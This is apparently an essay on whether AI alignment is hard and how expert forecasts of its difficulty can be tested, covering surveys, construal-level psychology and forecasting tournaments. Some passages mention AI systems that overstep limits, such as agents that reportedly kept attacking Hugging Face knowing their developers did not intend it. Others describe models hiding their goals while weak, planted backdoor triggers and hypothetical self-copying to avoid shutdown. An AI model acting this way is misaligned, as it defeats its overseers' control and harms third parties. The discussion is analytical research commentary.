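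Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case that alignment is very hard in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title is a claim about what happens if somebody builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with present methods. It leaves aside whether anyone will. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defended the book against a review by a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they spent years looking for solutions and found none. He thinks a lay reader shouldn't become as confident as they are after one short book.

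Part of the argument is that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers people approve of, which may not be true or good for them. If slaveholders had trained a model this way, Harms writes, it would have learned to defend slavery. A model may also learn accidental patterns in the training data along with the intended lesson. The book compares this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants, though humans want many other things. Harms concludes that no existing model is aligned, and that models seem friendly mostly because they are too weak to do serious harm.

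Good behaviour by today's models would not change his mind, so a fair test of his position needs different evidence. Researchers could plant hidden goals in a series of increasingly capable models and check whether one method, developed on the weakest, keeps finding and removing them. If it still worked without adjustment on models far more capable than those it was designed for, that would count heavily against the claim that present methods are bound to fail.

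Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for his colleagues, he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". But he told the publication Transformer, for *No, alignment isn't solved*, that the crucial difficulty will be overseeing systems smarter than the people in charge of them. It would count against his view if supervisors could reliably catch deliberate errors in work they could not have done themselves, and continued to do so as the gap in ability widened.

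Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are among those who think that alignment is easier than many fear. One argument for this is that the comparison with evolution is unfair, because developers can watch for drift in a model's goals and change its environment to correct it, which evolution did not do with humans. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith took seriously the possibility that AI systems will simply do what their developers train them to do. Wallace's review added that people may have to understand AI goals much better than they do now to learn how to build APS systems at all, in which case dangerous capability could not get far ahead of control.

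Bentham's Bulldog put numbers on this optimism. He gave a 70% chance that ordinary training will prevent catastrophic misalignment and, if it doesn't, a 70% chance that better methods will. Together, these estimates imply a 9% chance that neither works. But the second estimate applies only if ordinary training has failed. It might fail because models learn to hide their goals, which could defeat the better methods too. Lowering the second estimate to 30% would raise the overall chance of failure to 21%.

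The optimists would be wrong if models sought power despite heavy training against it, and did so more often as they became more capable. One incident in 2026 is at least awkward for them. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's agents recognised that their developers did not intend them to attack the AI platform Hugging Face, but continued the attack anyway. A single incident can't show a trend, and an optimist could reply that training had rewarded the agents more for completing tasks than for staying within limits.

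Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject forecasts of this kind as a guide to policy. The estimates above give them some support, since Carlsmith's own range spans a factor of 40 and the highest of the ten reviewers' overall figures is about three million times the lowest. No government could weigh costs against benefits with numbers this far apart. Carlsmith defends making such forecasts on the grounds that people's actions are in effect bets about the future whether or not they write down a forecast, and that vague words such as "significant risk" make it harder to find out where they disagree. His table of premises does show that Kokotajlo and the anonymous reviewer should be arguing about how society responds to failures rather than about the technical problem.

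The case against using such forecasts would weaken if forecasters put probabilities on more precise versions of the early steps, with dates a few years away, and the events then happened as often as predicted. Carlsmith acknowledged that his own premises are too loosely worded for this.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes three claims. People's values differ and change, so they don't provide a single fixed target for alignment. Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. And systems that are each aligned may cause harm together. For instance, AI agents that each follow the rules could send a public office more applications than its staff can handle.

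The second claim, about difficulty, relies partly on mathematics. No procedure can decide, for every program of a sufficiently general kind, whether it has a given non-trivial property, and alignment in all situations is such a property. Even for simpler neural networks, checking such a property can take an impractical amount of computation. Großmann notes that these results concern the worst case. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs will eventually stop, even though no program can decide this for all programs.

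So the title claims more than the argument shows about how hard it is to reduce a risk to an acceptable level. Großmann accepts that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions, and that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but he objects that rare failures accumulate. A model that fails once in a million uses will fail 100 times a day if people use it 100 million times a day. Whether this is acceptable depends on what a failure does. A hundred wrong train times are a nuisance, but even one escape from human control might be unacceptable.

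No observation can refute the mathematical results, but some could count against the conclusion Großmann draws from them. One would be several years of widespread use in which serious failures stayed rare and did not spread between systems. Another would be a proof that a capable general-purpose system is safe, if the proof held up outside the laboratory. Großmann discusses a proposal for such proofs but doubts that anyone can supply the accurate model of the world they require.

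### Whether success carries over

These writers are mostly looking at the same AI models. Hubinger is fairly content with present models and still considers the problem unsolved, while Bentham's Bulldog sees friendly models and expects their successors to be friendly too. The disagreement is about carry-over, meaning whether methods that work on present models will also work on far more capable ones. If $s$ is the probability that present methods work on present models, and $c$ is the probability that this success carries over, then the chance that present methods will be enough is

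$$s \times c$$

If two experts both put $s$ at 90%, but one puts $c$ at 80% and the other puts it at 10%, their overall estimates, $s \times c$, will be 72% and 9%. In a survey that covered only how well aligned today's models are, the two experts would appear to agree.

There are several reasons to expect a low $c$. Human feedback works only when people can tell good answers from bad ones, and they may not be able to once a system's work is beyond them. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models aren't really superhuman. A misaligned system might also behave well while it is too weak to gain from misbehaving. Carlsmith pointed out that this could last well beyond deployment, until a change in the system's circumstances made seeking power worth the risk. Harms expects that developers could go through several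 new approaches to training before they reach superintelligence, which would make experience with the present one less relevant.

On the other hand, more capable models may better understand what people want from them. Even Harms grants that models have behaved more nicely as they became able to learn that part of their training. If capabilities grow gradually, each generation also gives developers a chance to find and fix problems before the next. Researcher David Dalrymple told Transformer that current models were more aligned than he had anticipated, though he still put the existential risk from AI at 5% or more.

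How much comfort to take from a well-behaved model depends on how a misaligned one would have behaved in the same tests. By Bayes' rule, with the vertical bar meaning "given",

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{good behaviour})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{good behaviour})} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{good behaviour} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{good behaviour} \mid \text{misaligned})}$$

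Suppose an expert thinks a model is 50% likely to be aligned, and that an aligned model would pass the tests 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability of alignment to 83%. If a misaligned model would pass 95% of the time, because it is too weak to misbehave or clever enough to hide its goals, a pass raises that probability only to 51%. Optimists and pessimists can therefore honestly draw different conclusions from the same test result. Asking experts how often a misaligned model would pass would reveal more about their disagreement than asking how hard alignment is.

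Developers can measure part of $c$ by taking a method that worked on one generation of models and applying it unchanged to the next two or three. If its success rate falls as the models improve, that is evidence against carry-over, and a steady rate is evidence for it. But none of the models in such a test could take power from people, so experts would still have to judge whether the method would carry over to one that could.

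## Separating the effect of time horizon from everything else

An expert who doubts that today's alignment methods will work on far more capable models may have found a real obstacle. But the expert might also judge any problem differently when it is further in the future, even if nothing else about it changes. In the formula $x_i = D + b + e_i$, this horizon effect would be the part of the shared bias $b$ that depends on the date. Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge near and distant tasks, mostly with students as participants. Several findings suggest that distance makes a task look easier or its difficulty seem less important, but AI risks are also unfamiliar, which may have the opposite effect.

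### How people judge near and distant tasks

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal level theory. It holds that people think about distant events abstractly, in terms of their purpose, and about near events concretely, in terms of the steps involved. How easy something is depends on the steps, so the theory predicts that ease will matter less in decisions about the distant future.

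*Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) describes a test of this that the two first published in 1998. Students at Tel Aviv University chose between easy course assignments, with readings in Hebrew, and hard ones, with readings in English, a foreign language for them. The topics were either interesting, such as romantic love, or dull, such as the history of social psychology. Each student chose one assignment to start immediately and one to start nine weeks later, with a week to complete each. Students were willing to accept a duller topic to get easier readings when the assignment started immediately, but harder readings to get a more interesting topic when it started later.

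Trope and Liberman suggest that people give feasibility too little weight in such decisions, which is different from overestimating it. A student may know that the English readings will be hard and choose them anyway. An AI expert could answer "How hard is this problem?" accurately and still put a distant, very hard problem too high on a list of priorities. Surveyors who ask only for priorities couldn't detect this, so they should ask about difficulty separately.

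In another of their experiments, participants planned their hours for activities such as studying, paid work and watching television, either for the following week or for a week a year later. They planned 67.5 hours for the near week and 81.5 for the distant one. In the near week, people who planned more academic work planned less of everything else (a correlation of −0.42), but in the distant week this trade-off disappeared (0.09). AI experts who made the same mistake would expect a distant problem to receive more work than it will. They would then overestimate the chance that researchers will solve it by 2040, even if they knew exactly how much work it needs.

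Trope and Liberman also found that distance in time affects how people treat odds. People bid most for a likely win of a small prize when the gambles were to be played the same day, but most for an unlikely win of a large prize when the gambles were two months away. A funder with this tendency might overvalue long-shot research projects that start in a few years.

People may also generalise too readily when they predict the distant future. In a study that Trope and Liberman review, students read an essay in favour of Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon and predicted whether its writer would support withdrawal in other situations. Students who knew that someone had instructed the writer to argue for it made more cautious predictions about the next day, but not about a year later. By analogy, an expert who has seen a model behave well under close supervision might allow for the supervision when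 predicting what the model will do next month, but not when predicting how its successors will behave in 2040.

Confidence tends to fall as a task approaches (Gilovich, Kerr and Medvec, 1993). In a later study, *Mental Simulations, Affect, and Subjective Confidence*, students were less confident about a midterm exam on the day than three and a half weeks earlier. This seems to be partly because of thinking about how things could go better than they really do. Students who had to think this way a month before the exam felt no more confident than students on exam day.

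Nerves may also be part of the reason. In *What, Me Worry?*, Savitsky, Medvec and colleagues (1998) proposed that people feel aroused as they prepare for a task and mistake this arousal for doubt about their ability. They encouraged some participants to blame the arousal on "subliminal noise", and those participants expressed more confidence than the others.

If AI experts react in the same way, a problem should look harder to them when it is close. But the participants in these studies were judging their own future performance, as a developer does who has to show next month that a model is safe. A professor answering a questionnaire about 2028 isn't judging their own performance, so nerves probably cause little bias in expert surveys.

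People also underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work has run late before. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer. A later paper, *Backward planning*, cites similar findings for a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

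The thesis study doesn't demonstrate a horizon effect, because Buehler and colleagues didn't compare theses that were close to completion with ones that were further off. The students took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. If experts underestimate every project by the same factor, their estimates still put the projects in the right order and keep the right ratios between them. There would be a horizon effect only if the factor changed with the time horizon. The students' predictions preserved the order fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

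People's estimates also depend on whose work they are judging. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict how long someone else's task would take, the observers overestimated. An alignment researcher may therefore be too optimistic about her own project, while a machine-learning researcher in another field may be too pessimistic about it. This could easily look like a horizon effect if most of the experts in a survey work on near-term harms, because they are insiders when they rate those harms and outsiders when they rate long-term risks.

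Buehler and colleagues eliminated the optimism by instructing people to connect their predictions with relevant past experience. A surveyor can do the same for bank fraud by asking experts how long earlier anti-fraud programmes took to work, but not for preventing the loss of control over superhuman AI, because there are no earlier programmes to ask about.

This unfamiliarity could make distant problems look harder than they are. When participants in the planning studies thought aloud, they mostly described how they would do the task, and Buehler and colleagues believe that such plans make people too optimistic. An expert who can't imagine any plan for a novel problem lacks this reason for optimism. This is only a conjecture, since the participants were planning ordinary tasks, and unfamiliarity might instead make a problem look easy by hiding the obstacles. But the risks people call long-term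 are usually the unfamiliar ones, so researchers who survey experts could easily mistake an effect of unfamiliarity for an effect of time.

### A large replication

The evidence for construal level theory is weaker than it seemed twenty years ago. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory's central claim in 78 laboratories with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. In the part on time, 2,941 people chose between two descriptions of each of 19 everyday activities. For example, they could describe locking a door as "putting a key in the lock" (concrete) or "securing the house" (abstract). Half imagined doing the activities tomorrow and half imagined doing them next year.

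The theory predicts more abstract choices for next year. Psychologists measure such a difference as

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{far}} - \bar{x}_{\text{near}}}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}_{\text{far}}$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{near}}$ are the two groups' averages and $s$ is the standard deviation of individual answers. In 1998, Liberman and Trope had found a very large effect, $d = 0.92$, with only 32 participants. The new study found $d = 0.08$, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.16. On average, people chose 9.41 abstract descriptions for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow.

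An experiment would need 4,927 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, but the median sample in earlier experiments on distance and abstraction was 70. If the true effect is near 0.08, the large effects in the older literature are probably due in large part to chance and to journals' preference for positive results. Calderon and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of that literature that corrected for this bias and estimated the average effect to be close to zero.

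Defenders of the theory dispute the result. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, argues that some participants were inattentive or answered in a language that was not their own, that translations were poor, and that the suggestions of distance were weak or confusing. It also reports a new experiment that did find an effect of temporal distance.

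Inattention doesn't explain much. When Calderon and colleagues left out the 21.5% of participants who couldn't correctly recall when they were supposed to imagine the activities, $d$ stayed at 0.08, although the confidence interval then just included zero. The commentary's stronger objection is that the researchers didn't check the manipulation in the time experiment itself. When asked, people from the other parts of the project said "next year" felt much more distant than "tomorrow", but this doesn't prove that participants in the time experiment had the date in mind while choosing. The questionnaire is also flawed because people see many of the abstract descriptions as more positive. Correcting for this raised $d$ only to 0.12.

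Calderon and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the course assignments. FORRT's *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed replication for the 1998 paper as a whole, but that replication was of a different experiment in the paper.

The replication does weaken the explanation for the students' choices. If thinking about next year hardly makes people think more abstractly, abstraction can't easily account for large changes in what they choose. The students may have accepted hard assignments for another reason, such as expecting more free time nine weeks later. Anyone planning an AI survey should therefore treat the horizon effect as an open question and recruit enough people to detect a small one.

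### What the AI surveys mix together

In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey of global risks, respondents ranked adverse outcomes of AI technologies 30th in severity over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. Asking about the same item at two horizons is a good start, but the survey ranks severity, and a severe risk may be easy to prevent. The item also covers different problems at the two dates if respondents expect much more capable AI systems by 2036 than by 2028. And AI could rise from 30th to 5th with no change in its own severity rating, if the ratings of 25 other risks fell from above it to below it.

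AI Impacts' two questions about explainable AI come closer to measuring difficulty, but they differ in wording as well as date. One is about typical leading systems in 2028, and the other is about at least some systems in 2043. AI Impacts could have separated the effects of date and wording by writing four versions of one question, pairing 2028 or 2043 with "typical" or "at least some", and giving each version to a random quarter of respondents.

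Even that wouldn't isolate a horizon effect, because the later deadline leaves time for more work, so the surveyor would also have to fix the amount of work. O'Brien and colleagues fixed an amount of money, but their two-year window limits how long the work may last and doesn't vary how far away the harm is.

Experts also have no stable view of how far away advanced AI is. AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), its term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave the probability of HLMI by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the number of years until HLMI reached fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 a 50% probability of HLMI was 34 years away when the years were fixed and 17 years away when the probabilities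 were fixed.

AI Impacts assigned each respondent a question format at random, so the 17-year difference between formats is a framing effect, meaning a change caused by how the question is asked. It is larger than the 13-year change in the combined estimate between 2022 and 2023.

The difference was even greater when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. Respondents in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, but that they would do every occupation better and more cheaply only by 2116. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years, with 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio. AI Impacts doesn't know the cause. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may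 have reminded them of obstacles.

These differences are a problem for anyone who wants to compare the difficulty ratings of experts who expect advanced AI soon with those of experts who expect it late. Some experts would end up in one of the two groups merely because of the question they received.

Another approach is to check whether difficulty ratings changed as the expected date of HLMI moved closer. AI Impacts asked in several waves how hard Russell's problem, that machines do what people ask for and not what they want, is compared with other problems in AI:

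| Survey | Even odds of HLMI by | Years away | Difficulty of Russell's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | Lower than in 2022 and 2023 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | Higher than in 2016 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | Same pattern as in 2022 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | Not reported by Portfolio |

(*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2060 for the 2022 survey in most places, but also mentions 37 years, which would be 2059.)

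Difficulty ratings and the expected date of HLMI did not clearly move together. The reported rise in ratings came between 2016 and 2022, when the expected date moved only a year or two earlier. The expected wait for HLMI did shorten by about eight years in that period, but mostly because six years had passed. If a closer date made the problem look harder, the ratings should have risen most between 2022 and 2023, when the expected date moved 12 or 13 years earlier.

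Three waves of ratings aren't enough to rule out a horizon effect, though. Different people answered each time, and progress on other AI problems may have changed what they were comparing Russell's problem with. ChatGPT, released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, could have made advanced AI seem closer and, by following instructions fairly well, made Russell's problem seem easier. These two effects could have cancelled out in the ratings.

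A more informative test would compare individuals within one wave to see whether those who expected HLMI sooner rated Russell's problem as harder. It should include only people who received both questions and the same version of the timing question. Even then, a link could have other causes. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, so differences in training or culture could affect both answers.

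Hoes and Gilardi (2025) avoided such problems by randomly assigning people to read different headlines about AI in experiments. Warnings about existential risk raised concern about it without reducing concern about immediate harms, which is evidence against Crawford's complaint that talk of distant catastrophe distracts from present injustice. We can't infer from this whether time horizon affects experts' judgements of difficulty, because the participants were members of the public and answered questions about concern. The headlines also differed in the kinds of harm they described, as well as in how distant the harms were.

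### An experiment that varies one thing at a time

No published experiment appears to have asked AI experts to judge the same problem at different time horizons. Researchers could model one on the Tel Aviv experiment with course assignments, in which students had one week for either assignment and only the starting date changed.

Suppose someone plants a hidden behaviour in an AI model that appears only when the model reads a certain phrase. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard), experts rate how hard it would be for 500 researchers working for two years to develop a test that finds such a behaviour in at least 95 of 100 models. In the familiar case, the model approves fraudulent bank transfers. In the novel case, it copies itself to an outside computer to avoid being switched off. The researchers start in either January 2028 or January 2038, so there are four versions of the question,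 and each expert receives one at random.

The instructions have to keep everything except the time horizon the same. The two behaviours should cause the same amount of damage, and experts should assume the models, tools and knowledge of 2028 even if the work starts in 2038. Otherwise an expert could reasonably rate the later project as easier because researchers will know more by then, or as harder because models will be more capable. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" bundle together several things, including capability and the size of the harm.

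Suppose the average ratings are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Work starts in 2028 | Work starts in 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar problem | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Novel problem | 3.9 | 3.8 |

An ordinary survey would probably compare a familiar near-term harm with a novel long-term risk. It would find a gap of $3.8 - 3.0 = 0.8$, and readers might conclude that experts consider distant problems harder. With all four averages, we can calculate the horizon effect by comparing the two dates for each problem and taking the mean:

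$$\frac{(2.8 - 3.0) + (3.8 - 3.9)}{2} = -0.15$$

The effect of novelty comes from comparing the two problems at each date:

$$\frac{(3.9 - 3.0) + (3.8 - 2.8)}{2} = 0.95$$

The two effects add up to the gap of 0.8. In this example, distance makes problems look slightly easier, and the gap in the ordinary survey comes entirely from novelty.

The experimenters should also report the horizon effect for each problem, because averages can hide a difference between the problems. Here the effect is −0.2 for the familiar problem and −0.1 for the novel one, an average of −0.15. Effects of −0.6 and +0.3 would give the same average, but a more distant horizon would then make the familiar problem look much easier and the novel one harder.

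Neither effect shows by itself that experts are wrong in a particular direction. A horizon effect of −0.15 means that at least one of the two dates distorts their judgement, but they could be underrating the later project or overrating the earlier one. The novelty effect may not be a bias, because self-copying may really be harder to detect than fraud. To find out how much of it comes from unfamiliarity, the experimenters could give a random half of the experts who see the novel version a thorough briefing with worked examples, which should take longer than the five minutes of reading in Field's experiment. If the briefing lowered the ratings, unfamiliarity would be a likely cause, provided the briefing didn't also make the problem sound easy.

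One pair of problems would be too few, because any peculiarity of bank fraud or self-copying would look like an effect of novelty. With four pairs, each expert could rate one problem from each pair and see each of the four versions once. No expert would then rate the same problem at both dates, so it would be harder for them to guess the experiment's purpose and adjust their answers to be consistent.

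The experiment would need many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

answers. If the ratings have a standard deviation $s$ of 1 and the true effect is 0.15, each starting date needs about 700 answers, or 1,400 in total. The 1,580 people in ESPAI's 2024 wave would have been enough with one answer each. The 53 specialists in O'Brien and colleagues' survey would not, because with one answer each they could reliably reveal only a difference of about 0.8. If every expert rated four problems, 350 experts could provide the 1,400 answers. Even fewer might do, because comparing an expert's answers with one another removes the differences between people who rate everything as hard and people who rate everything as easy.

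Some experts will find it strange to imagine a project in 2038 that uses the technology of 2028, and may ignore the instruction to do so. The experimenters should ask the experts afterwards which date and technology they had in mind, since about a fifth of the participants in the replication's time experiment could not recall the date correctly. The experimenters could also give a separate random group the 2038 version without the instruction. Any difference between the two groups' ratings would show how much expected changes in technology affect judgements about distant problems. Experts should take such changes into account, so their effect on the ratings would not be a horizon effect.

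## Checking difficulty judgements against what happened

An experiment that varies only the date could show that time horizon changes experts' answers, but not which answers are right. To find that out, researchers have to record what experts expect and compare it with what happens. They have done this many times for the speed of AI progress, but rarely for the difficulty of reducing AI risks.

### Scoring a forecast

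The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. If $p$ is the stated probability of an event, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran in 2022 with 169 domain experts and superforecasters, included a question about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, according to the organisers' review, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Their scores are

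$$(0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.95 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (0.086 - 1)^2 \approx 0.84$$

Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. If no AI had reached gold, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, nearly perfect. One event can't show that either probability was unreasonable, since events with a probability of 8.6% happen about one time in twelve. But the experts thought the outcome 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, a reader who had considered the two probabilities equally credible should now favour the experts' figure by 3.7 to 1.

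Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If someone believes that the true probability is $q$ but reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. The term $q(1-q)$ remains even for an honest and well-informed forecaster, and it is largest for events that could go either way, so scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare. The forecasting platform Metaculus has disputed a claim that its score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI was close to chance. A forecaster who said either 29% or 71% every time would get about that score if the events happened exactly as often as stated. Such agreement between probabilities and frequencies is called calibration. Whether 0.207 is a good score depends on how predictable the events were.

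### What the tournament showed

The organisers highlighted four AI outcomes. Three were high scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Brier scores in this table treat each outcome as a yes-or-no event:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Brier score | Domain experts | Brier score |
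|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

The experts did better on all four outcomes, but the comparison overstates their skill. All four outcomes happened, so whoever gave the higher probability scored better, and someone who believed every claim about AI would have scored a perfect 0. The outcomes also share a cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, so they provide less evidence than four independent events would.

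Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. On average, individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Nobody has a trend line for the difficulty of preventing loss of control, so people who judge it can't use the method that worked best here.

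Forecasters underestimated some technologies, but they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among domain experts, while the actual amount was 0.01 million. Applying a correction learned from AI benchmarks, such as "expect everything sooner", would have made these forecasts worse.

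*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that domain experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, far more than the superforecasters did. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and the various long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

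This rules out a strong link better than a modest one. Random noise in either measure weakens a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{k_1 k_2}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the shares of the variation in each measure that are not noise. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but only 40% of the variation in accuracy over 38 questions reflects lasting skill, and 60% of the variation in risk estimates reflects settled opinion. (These figures are invented.) The observed correlation would be about 0.15, roughly the smallest that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from zero. More resolved questions would reduce the noise in the accuracy scores, and the next large batch resolves in 2030.

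### Misjudging the speed of AI progress

An expert can be wrong about how fast AI capabilities will arrive but right about how hard it will be to make capable systems safe, or the reverse. For example, someone who expected an AI to win olympiad gold in 2035 misjudged the timing, but may still be right about how many researcher-years it takes to find a model's hidden goals.

The best continuing record of the first error comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose organisers also ran the 2022 tournament. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey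 closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was therefore less dramatic than it looked, but the score still reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

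Something similar happened in spring 2026, when the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length was the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by year's end. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

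Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress, including his own as a LEAP panelist. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% that September. Todd and most other forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Forecasters who underestimate test scores don't necessarily underestimate harm, because harm also depends on how people use the systems.

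Some forecasts were roughly accurate or overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses forecasts for five benchmarks. The median forecast was about right on two, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cyberattack skills. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances to superintelligence within a few years, described faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later raised this figure to about 75%.

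The evidence up to late 2026 therefore suggests that most experts underestimated recent progress on benchmarks. But this evidence comes from a short period with one dominant cause, so it doesn't establish a permanent bias.

### A question about votes, read as a probability

The panel's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The organisers at first wrongly reported this figure, the survey's most quoted result, as the chance that the rapid scenario would happen.

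titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the difference matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 20% will choose it anyway. The expected share of votes is then

$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%$$

The organisers planned to score answers by squared error, so this expert's best answer would be 36%, even though the expert thinks rapid progress is only 23% likely. If the organisers scored by absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. Few people would work this out during a long survey. One superforecaster admitted he had misread the question, so the published average probably mixes answers to different questions.

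In December 2025 the organisers corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". They defended the question by saying it can be scored in 2030, whereas panelists may never agree on which scenario came true. titotal agreed that scoring is useful but recommended also asking for the probability directly. The criticism concerns one of 18 questions and doesn't affect the forecasts of benchmark scores.

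Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that can do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs and robots that can unload a dishwasher. Panelists had no option for stagnation, so the scenarios may have pulled their answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Neither argument measures the effect. To do that, the organisers would have to give a random half of the panel a set of scenarios that includes stagnation.

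### A forecast that included safeguards

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a 2025 study by the same organisers, distinguished the two kinds of error. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI passed certain tests, such as solving problems in virology experiments as well as teams of experts do.

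Most participants expected AI to match those teams only after 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that a model already had. This was an error about speed. The researchers also asked about countermeasures, and the median expert thought that stronger safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would cut the yearly risk to 0.4%. The residual ratio is therefore

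$$\rho = \frac{0.4\%}{1.5\%} \approx 0.27$$

so the experts thought this problem fairly easy to reduce if governments and companies took the measures. That judgement may be right even though the same people badly misjudged when AI would pass the virology test. Nobody has tested it, because no country has adopted the whole package.

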